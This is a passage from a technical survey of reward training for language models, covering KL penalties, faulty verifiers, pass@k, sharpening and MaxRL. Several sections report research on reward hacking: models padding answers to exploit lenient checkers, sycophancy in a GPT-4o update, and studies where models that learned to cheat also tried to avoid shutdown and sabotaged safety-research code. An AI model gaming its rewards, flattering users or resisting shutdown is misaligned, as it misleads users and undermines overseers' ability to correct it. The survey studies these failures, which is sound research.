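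The exact formula is less certain, because log M without the square root explained 99.0%. Paired tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies but could not distinguish between the formulas for the smallest. The million-comparison figure is also outside the tested range, and the experiments reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training one with RL.

### Why a KL penalty may not be enough

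Both results so far treat KL as a budget that limits the damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this budget may not limit the damage at all if the proxy sometimes makes enormous errors. The paper writes the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and the result depends on how quickly errors become less likely as their size increases. The probability of large errors falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

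Suppose the reward's errors on the reference model's responses are heavy-tailed, with a 1/t² chance of an error larger than t. The reference model then produces an error above 10,000 once in 100 million responses. A model that does so once in a thousand responses raises its average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only about 0.01. Producing errors above a million once in 100,000 responses gives the same gain with a KL divergence of less than 0.0002. The model's other responses need not improve. If the errors are normally distributed, larger errors become rare so quickly that getting the same gain from them requires a larger KL divergence.

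Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors make the proxy heavy-tailed but true quality is light-tailed, some models achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence from the reference model and no improvement in true quality. The proof shows that such models exist, but whether training finds them depends on how it proceeds. More reassuringly, Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the optimum grows without limit as β falls.

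The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring token sequences on one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, found only sequences with modest rewards and extremely low probabilities. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Failure from heavy tails is therefore more a concern for future rewards than for current ones. The independence assumption is less plausible, and Kwa and colleagues expect it to fail in practice. It fails in the toy case, where the judge overrates only a wrong program. Correctness still collapses there, even though the judge's scores never exceed 2 and so cannot be heavy-tailed.

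Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value never lowers the expected true reward. They prove that, over all stochastic policies, this is possible only in trivial cases, where one of the rewards is constant or both rank every policy the same way. In all other cases, because expected reward is linear in the probabilities, some shift of probability raises one reward and lowers the other. In the toy case with the original checker, moving 5 points of probability from B to D and 1 point from A to D raises the pass rate by 1 point and lowers correctness by 5.

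The theorem covers all possible changes, but training makes only some of them. Along the path of tilted distributions, the same checker raised correctness from 35% towards 87.5%. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, with a correction to the original theorem, that useful unhackable proxies exist if the choice is limited to a finite set of policies. A developer therefore cannot certify a proxy from the reward alone, and also needs to consider which models training is likely to reach.

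### Which checker errors do damage

Programs that run tests or compare answers seem less exposed to these problems than learned reward models, but they make mistakes too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces most reward hacking to compression, in which an evaluator reduces many qualities to one score, so a valid proof and an invented argument can get the same score. This "proxy compression hypothesis" is more a way of organising the literature than a tested theory. It does not identify which errors matter, but recent experiments do, at least for small models.

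A checker that makes new random errors on every attempt does surprisingly little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on short Python problems. For each group of responses, they inverted all the test results with a chosen probability. At error rates up to 20%, the average score on separate problems stayed within 1 point of training with clean results. At 30% it was about 2 points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. Up to 30%, the intervals are wider than the differences (at 20%, from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8), so the experiment does not establish a safe threshold.

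Inverting every result in a group reverses the sign of each GRPO advantage. If this happens with probability 0.2, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one. The updates therefore still point in the right direction on average, which is why training can tolerate so much error. Independent errors on single responses can change the ranking of responses within a group, and in a few runs at a 10% error rate they did somewhat more damage than inverting whole groups.

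Results varied more when language models acted as judges, predicting the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, after which the real score fell while the judge's score kept rising. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once and did not test errors that recur on the same responses.

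**Errors that keep or corrupt the ranking.** In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could compute the true reward exactly. The model is given a request to use a computer system, and outputs whether an access policy allows it and which features of the request determined that decision. The policy is a small program, so an exhaustive calculation can identify those features. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several faulty checkers for 150 steps and also scored every response with the exact checker. The starting score on new policies was 0.73.

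| Checker used in training | True score after training (one or two runs) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Calculates reasons from a policy with one rule missing | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.87 |
| Misreads each feature at random, 5% of the time | 0.82 |
| Misreads each feature at random, 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 |
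| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.71 |
| Rewards naming the true reasons, ignores extra ones | 0.69 |
| Rewards any set of features that is enough to fix the decision | 0.67, 0.64 |

The checkers in the first three faulty rows often give the wrong score but mostly put responses in the right order. GRPO compares responses within a group, so the order of the scores matters more than their level, and these errors were therefore nearly harmless. The checker that scored only the decision failed because almost every response had the decision right. As a result, 137 of the 150 steps had only zero advantages, and the model learned nothing from them.

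The last two checkers produced reward hacking. Neither penalises unnecessary reasons, so the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three determined the decision. Under the last checker, the model's proxy score reached 0.94 on new policies while its true score fell below its starting point. Arunkumar and colleagues call such checkers optimistic because they overrate responses on average, and estimate that optimistic errors do 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same amount of misranking.

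Repeating the experiments with different software, models and numerical precision gave a ratio of 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the original ratio can't be assumed to hold in other settings. The last checker lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of the original 0.22, and five planned attempts to explain the difference failed. The 15% noise result does not contradict Plesner and colleagues, because a 15% error rate on each of ten features leaves only about a fifth of the responses free of error.

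**Persistent acceptance of wrong answers.** A test suite that misses a bug will miss it every time. It scores the faulty program exactly as high as a correct one, so this is the kind of error that the toy checker made with D. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when such errors multiply during training without a KL penalty. They consider a checker that accepts all correct responses and some wrong ones. The ratio of accepted errors to correct responses grows exactly when

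(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

Here each s is the direction in parameter space that makes one group of responses more likely. H stands for accepted errors, G for correct responses and N for rejected ones, and q is the share of accepted responses that are errors. The second term can't be negative, and it grows with q, so errors that are already common tend to spread. The first term is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. When it is negative, it may limit the errors.

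The result in the toy case depends heavily on the starting probabilities. D starts rarer than B and C, so the first policy-gradient step raises its probability least, and it becomes rarer relative to the correct programs. If B and D swapped starting probabilities, the same update would favour D. In simple simulations by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose throughout when errors made up 10% of accepted responses at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

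Their language-model experiment began at 50%. The model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The checker read only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a misleading hint that satisfied it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The set-up was deliberately unfavourable, since the researchers had first taught the model the shortcut, but it shows how complete the failure can be.

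The training data could not have revealed that some accepted answers were wrong, because the responses, scores and gradients would have been identical if all of them had been correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can tell the two cases apart from that record alone. Someone has to bring in outside knowledge of what a correct answer is, for example by auditing a sample, which is one way to limit a proxy's errors.

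Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, looked for the same damage with an ordinary test suite and found hardly any. The study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, with GRPO on 250 Python problems. Half the runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other half used about a hundred generated tests per problem. After 400 steps, models trained on the larger suite scored 0.20 points higher on new problems, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.75 points. This was within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had registered, along with the main comparison, before seeing the results.

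The weak tests rewarded bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found real bugs in about 48% of them. Most of the rest failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests. In about 12% of the groups with any passing program, all the passing programs were these false passes, so only false passes received a positive advantage. But their share of the rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that training selected existing mistakes and did not teach the model to exploit the tests.

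The results probably differ from those of Moya and colleagues because the errors were of a different kind. In the digit task, one shortcut worked on every prompt, so each reward for it strengthened the same behaviour everywhere. The bugs in Zhang's study were scattered. On the problem that produced them most persistently, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Two other small models gave similar results, but all three had at most 1.5 billion parameters and solved short problems, so the study is weak evidence about a capable agent that can search for weaknesses over hundreds of turns. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments in which systematic false acceptances, unlike random ones, led to outcomes ranging from a poor plateau to collapse.

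### Sycophancy in a deployed model

The best-known case outside the laboratory is OpenAI's late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon complained that the updated model flattered them and endorsed doubtful ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem partly to an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes rate agreement highly even when it does not help them. OpenAI judged that the new signal had weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

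OpenAI released the update after good results in offline tests and a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The user trial was unlikely to catch this error because it measured whether users liked the responses, as the reward did. OpenAI diagnosed the problem afterwards, and the update combined several changes, so its account does not isolate how much the ratings contributed. The account does describe the same pattern as the judge example, with measured approval improving while the quality that the developer cared about got worse.

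Wang and colleagues group sycophancy with long-windedness and confident formatting, as surface traits that correlate with approval and are easier for a model to produce than better reasoning. They consider sycophancy a mild form of reward hacking. In more serious forms, a model invents its reasoning, exploits its judge's biases, or alters the tests and logs people use to supervise it.

### Whether learned hacking spreads

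A model that learns to cheat on one kind of task can also start to behave badly in other situations. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on about a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting flawed grading methods on small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models went on to exploit graders in new settings and preferred less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1, the most capable of the models, also showed unrelated bad behaviour, including attempts to avoid being shut down. Because the models were trained by supervised fine-tuning on written examples, the experiment shows that such behaviour can spread once a model has learned it, but not that reward training would have produced it.

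*Countdown-Code* (2026) is a test bed for the reward-training stage. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, using a solution file and a test file. Arithmetic gives the true reward exactly, while the proxy reward depends on whether the test passes. The paper counts a response as hacking when the test passes but the solution is wrong. According to Moya and colleagues' summary, the paper found that RL can amplify hacks a model learned in earlier fine-tuning. Zhang traces those hacks to contaminated distillation data, meaning flawed examples produced by another model. A few bad demonstrations may therefore matter more when reward training follows, because the model already has a behaviour that the proxy can reinforce.

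The most realistic test comes from Anthropic. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with RL on coding tasks from the company's production training. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to behave badly elsewhere, for example by sabotaging code for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

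That last result suggests that the spread depends on what the model associates with an exploit, not only on a wrong answer earning a reward. Zhang points out that ordinary bugs that slip past a weak test suite carry no suggestion of cheating. They might therefore do little harm to a model's wider behaviour, but Zhang's experiment did not test this.

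## Whether reward training adds abilities or reweights existing ones

Zhang found that reward training selected mistakes the model was already making and taught it no new ones. Many researchers suspect that it likewise adds no new abilities and only makes likely what the reference model could already do. In the tilted distribution, a response whose probability starts at zero stays at zero, which seems to support them. But a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, so in principle it can already write any proof or program. Anyone who says reward training adds no abilities therefore has to specify how many attempts the reference model gets.

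### One attempt and many

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1%, that is 1% in one attempt and 92% in 256. To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers draw n responses, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

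1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k responses picked from the n are all wrong.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Suppose the reference model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and the trained model solves them in 90% and 0% of attempts, respectively. Pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

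Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after training with checker rewards. The trained models did better when allowed few attempts per problem, but the starting models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. In one run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

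| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Over many attempts, a starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the AIME 2024 math competition at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Some correct answers could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. They found at least one valid solution for five of six rarely solved problems with the starting model and four of six with the trained one.

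If the checker is correct, the tilted distribution makes every correct response at least as likely as before, so at the exact optimum pass@k could not fall for any k. The fall in pass@256 must therefore come from training's failure to reach that optimum, and it varies with the algorithm. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, and three matched or slightly beat the starting model's pass@256 on the same test problems. Adding a small KL penalty made no difference to pass@1 but gave a much lower pass@128. Objectives that preserve diversity, such as MaxRL, are designed to avoid this loss.

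Critics have replied that the training was too short or the tasks unsuitable. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarises two such replies. In the ProRL paper, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the starting model fails even with extensive sampling. Yuan and colleagues (2025) report similar gains on an artificial task that requires a model to combine skills it already has. Training length alone can't explain the disagreement, since more steps made pass@256 worse in the run above, although 450 steps is not many. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger-scale training would change the result.

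They also found that distillation from DeepSeek-R1 raised a smaller model's pass@k at every k they tested, and concluded that distillation can add abilities where RL cannot. However, DeepSeek trained R1 with RL, so the contrast shows that a small model can learn more from a strong teacher than from its own attempts, but not that reward contributed nothing to the teacher's abilities.

### Rewarding correctness or confidence

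A stronger version of the sceptical claim is that reward training only makes a model's most probable responses more probable. This is called distribution sharpening, and it needs no checker. It can be done by raising every response's probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescaling so that they sum to 1. In the four-program example, α = 2 raises the probability of the faulty program A from 60% to 83% and lowers the probability of a correct program from 35% to 17%. Sharpening helps only when the model's more probable responses are better than its average response.

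In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) compared sharpening with reward for correct answers in a single RL procedure, changing only the score and the KL term. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for 1,000 steps on mathematics problems and tested it on three competitions. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
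| No training | 29.5 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
| No training, beam search for a high-probability response | 30.0 | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| Reward for probability under the starting model | 12.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| The same, stopped early | 35.4 | 28.5 | 13.6 |
| Training towards the sharpened distribution, α = 1.25 | 35.2 | 28.3 | 15.3 |
| Reward for correct answers | 40.9 | 32.2 | 16.6 |
| Reward for correct answers, weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001) | 45.3 | 35.8 | 16.0 |

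Rewarding a response's probability failed because every extra token lowers it, so very short responses score best. The score kept rising while accuracy fell, so the problem was the objective rather than the optimiser. When Mittal and colleagues held response length constant in a similar run with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, final accuracy on the MATH-500 problem set was 60.0% instead of 19.6%.

Mild sharpening did better than the paper's conclusions suggest. With α = 1.25 and no information about correct answers, it achieved half of the gain from reward training on AIME 2024 and about four-fifths on HMMT 2025, but only a small part on AIME 2025. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points on it mean little. On easier problems, sharpening sometimes beat reward training. Beam search with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 69.2% on MATH-500 without reward training, compared with 66.9% after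 reward training.

The experiment is good evidence that a checker supplies information that the model's own confidence lacks, especially on hard problems. It doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because training can reweight a model's existing responses by correctness as well as by confidence. Reward training raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 45.6% to 66.7%, but the reversals Yue and colleagues reported often needed more than 16 attempts to appear.

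### New strategies from known steps

Nobody can be sure which strategies an ordinary language model's pretraining data contained, so Abdulsalam and colleagues built a small artificial language. Each of its 20 symbols can expand into certain strings, and those strings can contract back into the symbol. They pretrained a model from scratch on random chains of these single steps, then gave it long strings to contract into one symbol within 256 tokens. The reward depended on the format and the final symbol, not on whether the steps in between were valid.

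The harder problems can't be solved one step at a time within the token limit, so the model has to merge steps. For example, if *ae* contracts to *c* and *bc* contracts to *a*, then *bae* can contract directly to *a*. The pretrained model had never seen a merged step, and it solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest of five levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After GRPO, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts, although it had trained on only the three easier levels.

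The comparison method was rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which is supervised training on the model's own successful responses. RFT improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving. Both methods produced merged steps, but many of RFT's were invalid. A response can contain an invalid step and still end in the right symbol, and RFT copies the whole response. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that GRPO instead changes the frequency of a step in proportion to

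share of successful responses containing it − share of failed responses containing it.

Suppose 4 of 16 responses succeed, and an invalid step appears in 2 of those 4 and in 9 of the 12 failures. GRPO discourages the step because it is less common in successes (50%) than in failures (75%). RFT trains only on the successes, so half of its examples contain the step.

This explanation is incomplete. A baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so with fresh samples at every update, training on successes alone would also make the invalid step less likely on average. Contrasting successes with failures matters more when batches are small or several updates reuse the same samples. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves and could explain some of its advantage on the hard levels.

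Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They gave the logic gates meaningless names, taught the model to remove one gate at a time, and then used GRPO with a reward for the final answer. They tested the model on circuits too long to simplify one gate at a time, with 40 circuits at each of four levels of difficulty. The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts. Before GRPO, it rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also learned to replace "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, and did so correctly in seven of nine circuits, although no training stage had demonstrated or required this.

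These strategies are new in practice, since the starting model almost never produced them, but they are built from steps it could already perform. Merged steps developed less when pretraining included just as many contractions but fewer of them in unbroken sequences. The token limit made shortcuts the only way to earn reward on hard problems, and most real tasks create no such pressure.

### The base-model barrier

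Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculate how the cost of reward training depends on the starting model. Their theory covers a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. Each prompt has one correct response of N tokens, and each token is one of V options. If the starting model gives the correct response probability α, a version of the policy gradient can reduce the error on that prompt to ε with a number of reward checks of roughly

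(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²,

where γ measures how clearly the model's features separate right tokens from wrong ones. This is affordable when α is 1%. When the model does no better than random guessing, α is 1/V^N, and the cost grows exponentially with the length of the response.

The average error over all prompts depends on the prompts where the model is weakest. Suppose the starting model gives the correct response with probability at least α = 1% on 90% of prompts and does no better than chance on the rest. The amount of training needed to bring the average error down to about 10% then depends on 1/α, which is 100. Going much lower requires learning the remaining prompts, and the amount of training needed for that depends on V^N. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this α the likelihood quantile. They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm that uses only final rewards can do substantially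 better.

With feedback on each step, the number of attempts needed no longer grows exponentially with the number of steps. The problem is like opening a lock with 128 dials of 32 positions each. Someone who can test only complete combinations may need 32^128 attempts, a number with 193 digits. If each dial clicks when it is right, 32 × 128 = 4,096 attempts are enough. In a simulation with these dimensions, the starting model had almost no chance of success on 4 of 32 types of prompt. Rewarding only the final result did not improve any of the four in 4,000 training steps, while rewarding each step of the answer raised their average.

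The theory assumes that the step rewards are always correct, and its lower bound describes the hardest cases. Real problems usually have many correct solutions, and practice on one problem can help with another. The model in the artificial language may have got past the barrier this way, by learning merged steps on problems within its reach and reusing them on harder ones.

Clay and colleagues tested step rewards on a single problem from AIME 2025. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training on final answers, and 92.2% after training that also gave credit for five intermediate results. They take this as evidence that step rewards can teach behaviour the starting model almost never produces. However, a model that succeeds in 3.9% of attempts already has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. When they first trained the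 model to avoid the solution, so that it started at 0%, step rewards increased its partial credit but left its success rate at 0%. The experiment therefore shows that step rewards can greatly speed up learning, but not that they can teach a model to solve a problem it never solves at the start. The researchers also knew the solution in advance. Without one, similar feedback could come from using the model's own continuations to estimate the probability of success after each step.

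### How much comes from on-policy sampling

Unlike ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reward training uses a score and learns from the model's own samples. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied how these differences affect forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept far more of their old abilities.

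Forgetting increased with the KL divergence, measured on the new task, between the starting model and the trained one. This relationship explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment.

The toy case shows why the source of the samples matters. A model that always answers C passes the checker every time, and so does one that spreads its answers over B, C and D in their old proportions. The KL divergence from the reference model, KL(π‖π0), is 2.30 for the model that always answers C and 0.92 for the other, the lowest possible for a model that always passes. Training on the model's own successes tends to keep it near the old proportions, while training on demonstrations moves it towards whichever answers the demonstrator wrote.

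Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed that RL is not essential for limiting forgetting. In the image experiment, they calculated which perfectly accurate set of answers was closest to the starting model, and SFT on those answers caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL. They also found that on-policy training without negative examples kept the model close to its starting point, which is evidence against another group's explanation that RL's advantage comes from learning from failures.

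On-policy sampling explains much of what a model keeps, but it does not identify which samples are correct. Mittal and colleagues used on-policy samples throughout, and final accuracy on AIME 2024 ranged from 12.0% to 45.3% depending on the objective. Clay and colleagues trained models with random scores on 100 mathematics prompts. This improved the mathematics results of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already favoured correct answers, but cut a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 86% to about 32%. Yue, Mittal and Shenfeld all relied heavily on Qwen models, so some of the gains they measured may depend less on the information in the reward than gains in other models would.

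### Comparison with frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and little training by current standards. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues used about 460,000 sampled responses, less than 1% of the number used to train Reflection AI's Beam. The strongest systems now solve many problems that models recently could not. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of the very hard mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The best score when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 was about 5%.

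That progress makes it implausible that the limits of the small models in these studies apply to post-training in general. But it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reward, because between 2025 and 2026 developers also changed their pretraining data, model sizes, tools, distillation methods and the computing they spend on each answer. The score also does not show how often the pretrained model behind GPT-6 Astra would solve the same problems in a thousand attempts. To isolate reward's share, researchers would need to train copies of one pretrained model on different signals with equal computing, then compare them over a wide range of k.

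## Training towards a target distribution

Post-training can also start from a target distribution instead of a score. The developer specifies how probable each response should be, and training reduces the divergence between the model and this target. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman applied this approach to controlled text generation in 2021. They built the target from user-specified constraints, then trained a generator to match it (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, *MaD-RL*, 2026). Their training method fine-tunes the model on its own samples and gives more weight to those that the target favours (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, *PosteriorBench*, 2026).

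A year later, Korbak and colleagues identified the tilted distribution as the target of KL-penalised reward training and concluded that avoiding distribution collapse "requires moving beyond the RL paradigm". *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to most methods in use, including RL with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty.

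| Method | What training maximises | Target | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | average log π(x) over the training text | the training text | forward KL |
| Supervised fine-tuning | average log π(y \| x) over demonstrations | the demonstrations | forward KL |
| Distillation on a teacher's responses | average log π(y \| x) over those responses | the teacher | forward KL |
| On-policy distillation | average log(teacher's probability / π(y \| x)) over the model's own responses | the teacher | reverse KL |
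| RL with a 0/1 reward | average reward | the model's own successes | forward KL, to first order |
| MaxRL | logarithm of the average reward | the model's own successes | forward KL |

The first four methods have a fixed target. In the last two rows, the target is the model's own distribution restricted to outputs that pass the checker, so it can change whenever the model changes.

### The model's own successes as a target

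Let r(y) be 1 if response y passes and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability that a sampled response passes. Removing the failures and rescaling the rest gives the success-conditioned distribution:

π⁺(y) = r(y) π(y) / p.

In the four-program example, p is 0.40. Dividing the probabilities of the three passing programs by 0.40 gives 0.625 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.125 for D, while A gets zero.

The forward KL divergence from the model to this target has a simple form. By definition,

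KL(π⁺‖π) = Σ π⁺(y) log( π⁺(y) / π(y) ).

Only passing responses contribute to the sum, and for each of them the ratio π⁺(y)/π(y) equals 1/p. The logarithm is therefore the same in every term, and since the probabilities π⁺(y) add up to 1,

KL(π⁺‖π) = log(1/p) = −log p.

The divergence is 0.92 in the example and falls to zero as p approaches 1. Minimising it is the same as maximising log p.

The gradient of log p is (1/p)∇p, which equals the average of ∇log π over the model's successful responses. For the logits of A, B, C and D, the gradient is −0.60, +0.375, +0.15 and +0.075. Each value is 2.5 times its counterpart under the ordinary policy gradient (−0.24, +0.15, +0.06 and +0.03). With only one prompt, then, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in size.

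### The success probability and its logarithm

With many prompts, the factor 1/p changes how much each prompt influences the shared parameters. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, derive the relation between the two objectives from the series

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Since (1 − p)^k is 1 minus pass@k, differentiating term by term gives

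∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary RL keeps only the leading term, ∇pass@1, which is ∇p. The later terms matter most for prompts that the model rarely solves.

Estimating the whole series would require unlimited samples. Tajwar and colleagues propose MaxRL, which draws N responses, sums ∇log π over the K that succeed, and divides by K, where the standard estimator divides by N. They prove that dividing by K gives an unbiased estimate of the first N terms of the series. Drawing more samples therefore brings the objective closer to log p, whereas in ordinary RL it only reduces the noise. The practical version of MaxRL subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by that mean, where GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the example, a passing response gets an advantage of +1.5 and a failing one −1, compared with +1.22 and −0.82 under GRPO.

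GRPO's objective was less obvious, because the method introduced division by the standard deviation as a form of normalisation. Davis and Recht (2025) derived the objective in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* For 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and 1/√(p(1 − p)) is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p. With large groups, GRPO therefore maximises arcsin √p. The table compares the weight each objective puts on a prompt's ∇p.

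| Success probability | Expected reward | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 terms | log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 40% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives equal weight to prompts the model almost always solves and prompts it almost never solves. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this contributes to the drop in pass@k when the training set contains many easy prompts.

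Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. All of them increase with p, so a sufficiently flexible model maximizes all of them by always answering correctly. Davis and Recht compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better option depends on the task. They also point out that log p is a true maximum-likelihood objective only when a question has a single correct answer.

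Real training stops well before the optimum, however, and the weights made a large difference in experiments by Tajwar and colleagues. They trained a network with 3 million parameters to find paths through a million generated mazes, and compared MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that does not rescale its advantages. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze did better at every pass@k than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 samples beat GRPO with 128. On a fixed set of school mathematics problems, GRPO and RLOO at first improved a 360-million-parameter language model faster than MaxRL did, but they peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL overtook them after about 30 passes, and only MaxRL consistently kept pass@k above the starting model's.

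The paper's largest test of MaxRL used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics prompts and 1,000 training steps. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on four test sets, and it improved on the starting model's pass@k in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL used repeated samples 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficiently as GRPO. The method currently assumes 0/1 rewards and fresh samples at every update.

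MaxRL's better pass@k is more likely to come from continued learning on prompts that the other methods neglect than from more varied correct answers to a single question. During training, the MaxRL models produced at least one correct response to more of the prompts than the GRPO models did. The results do not show that MaxRL makes the correct answers to a single question more varied, since for one prompt it updates the model in the same direction as ordinary RL.

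### Why reward training narrows outputs

The usual explanation for narrowing is the direction of the KL divergence. Minimising KL(model‖target) penalises a model heavily for producing responses that the target excludes and only lightly for missing some that it includes, so the model may settle on a single peak of the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in earlier methods, including RL with checkers, to this "mode-seeking" behaviour.

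GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this intuition does not transfer reliably to KL-penalised RL. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty changes the optimum as well as the divergence, and the optimum may itself be narrow. They found that with a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, the optimum tends to be concentrated whichever direction is used.

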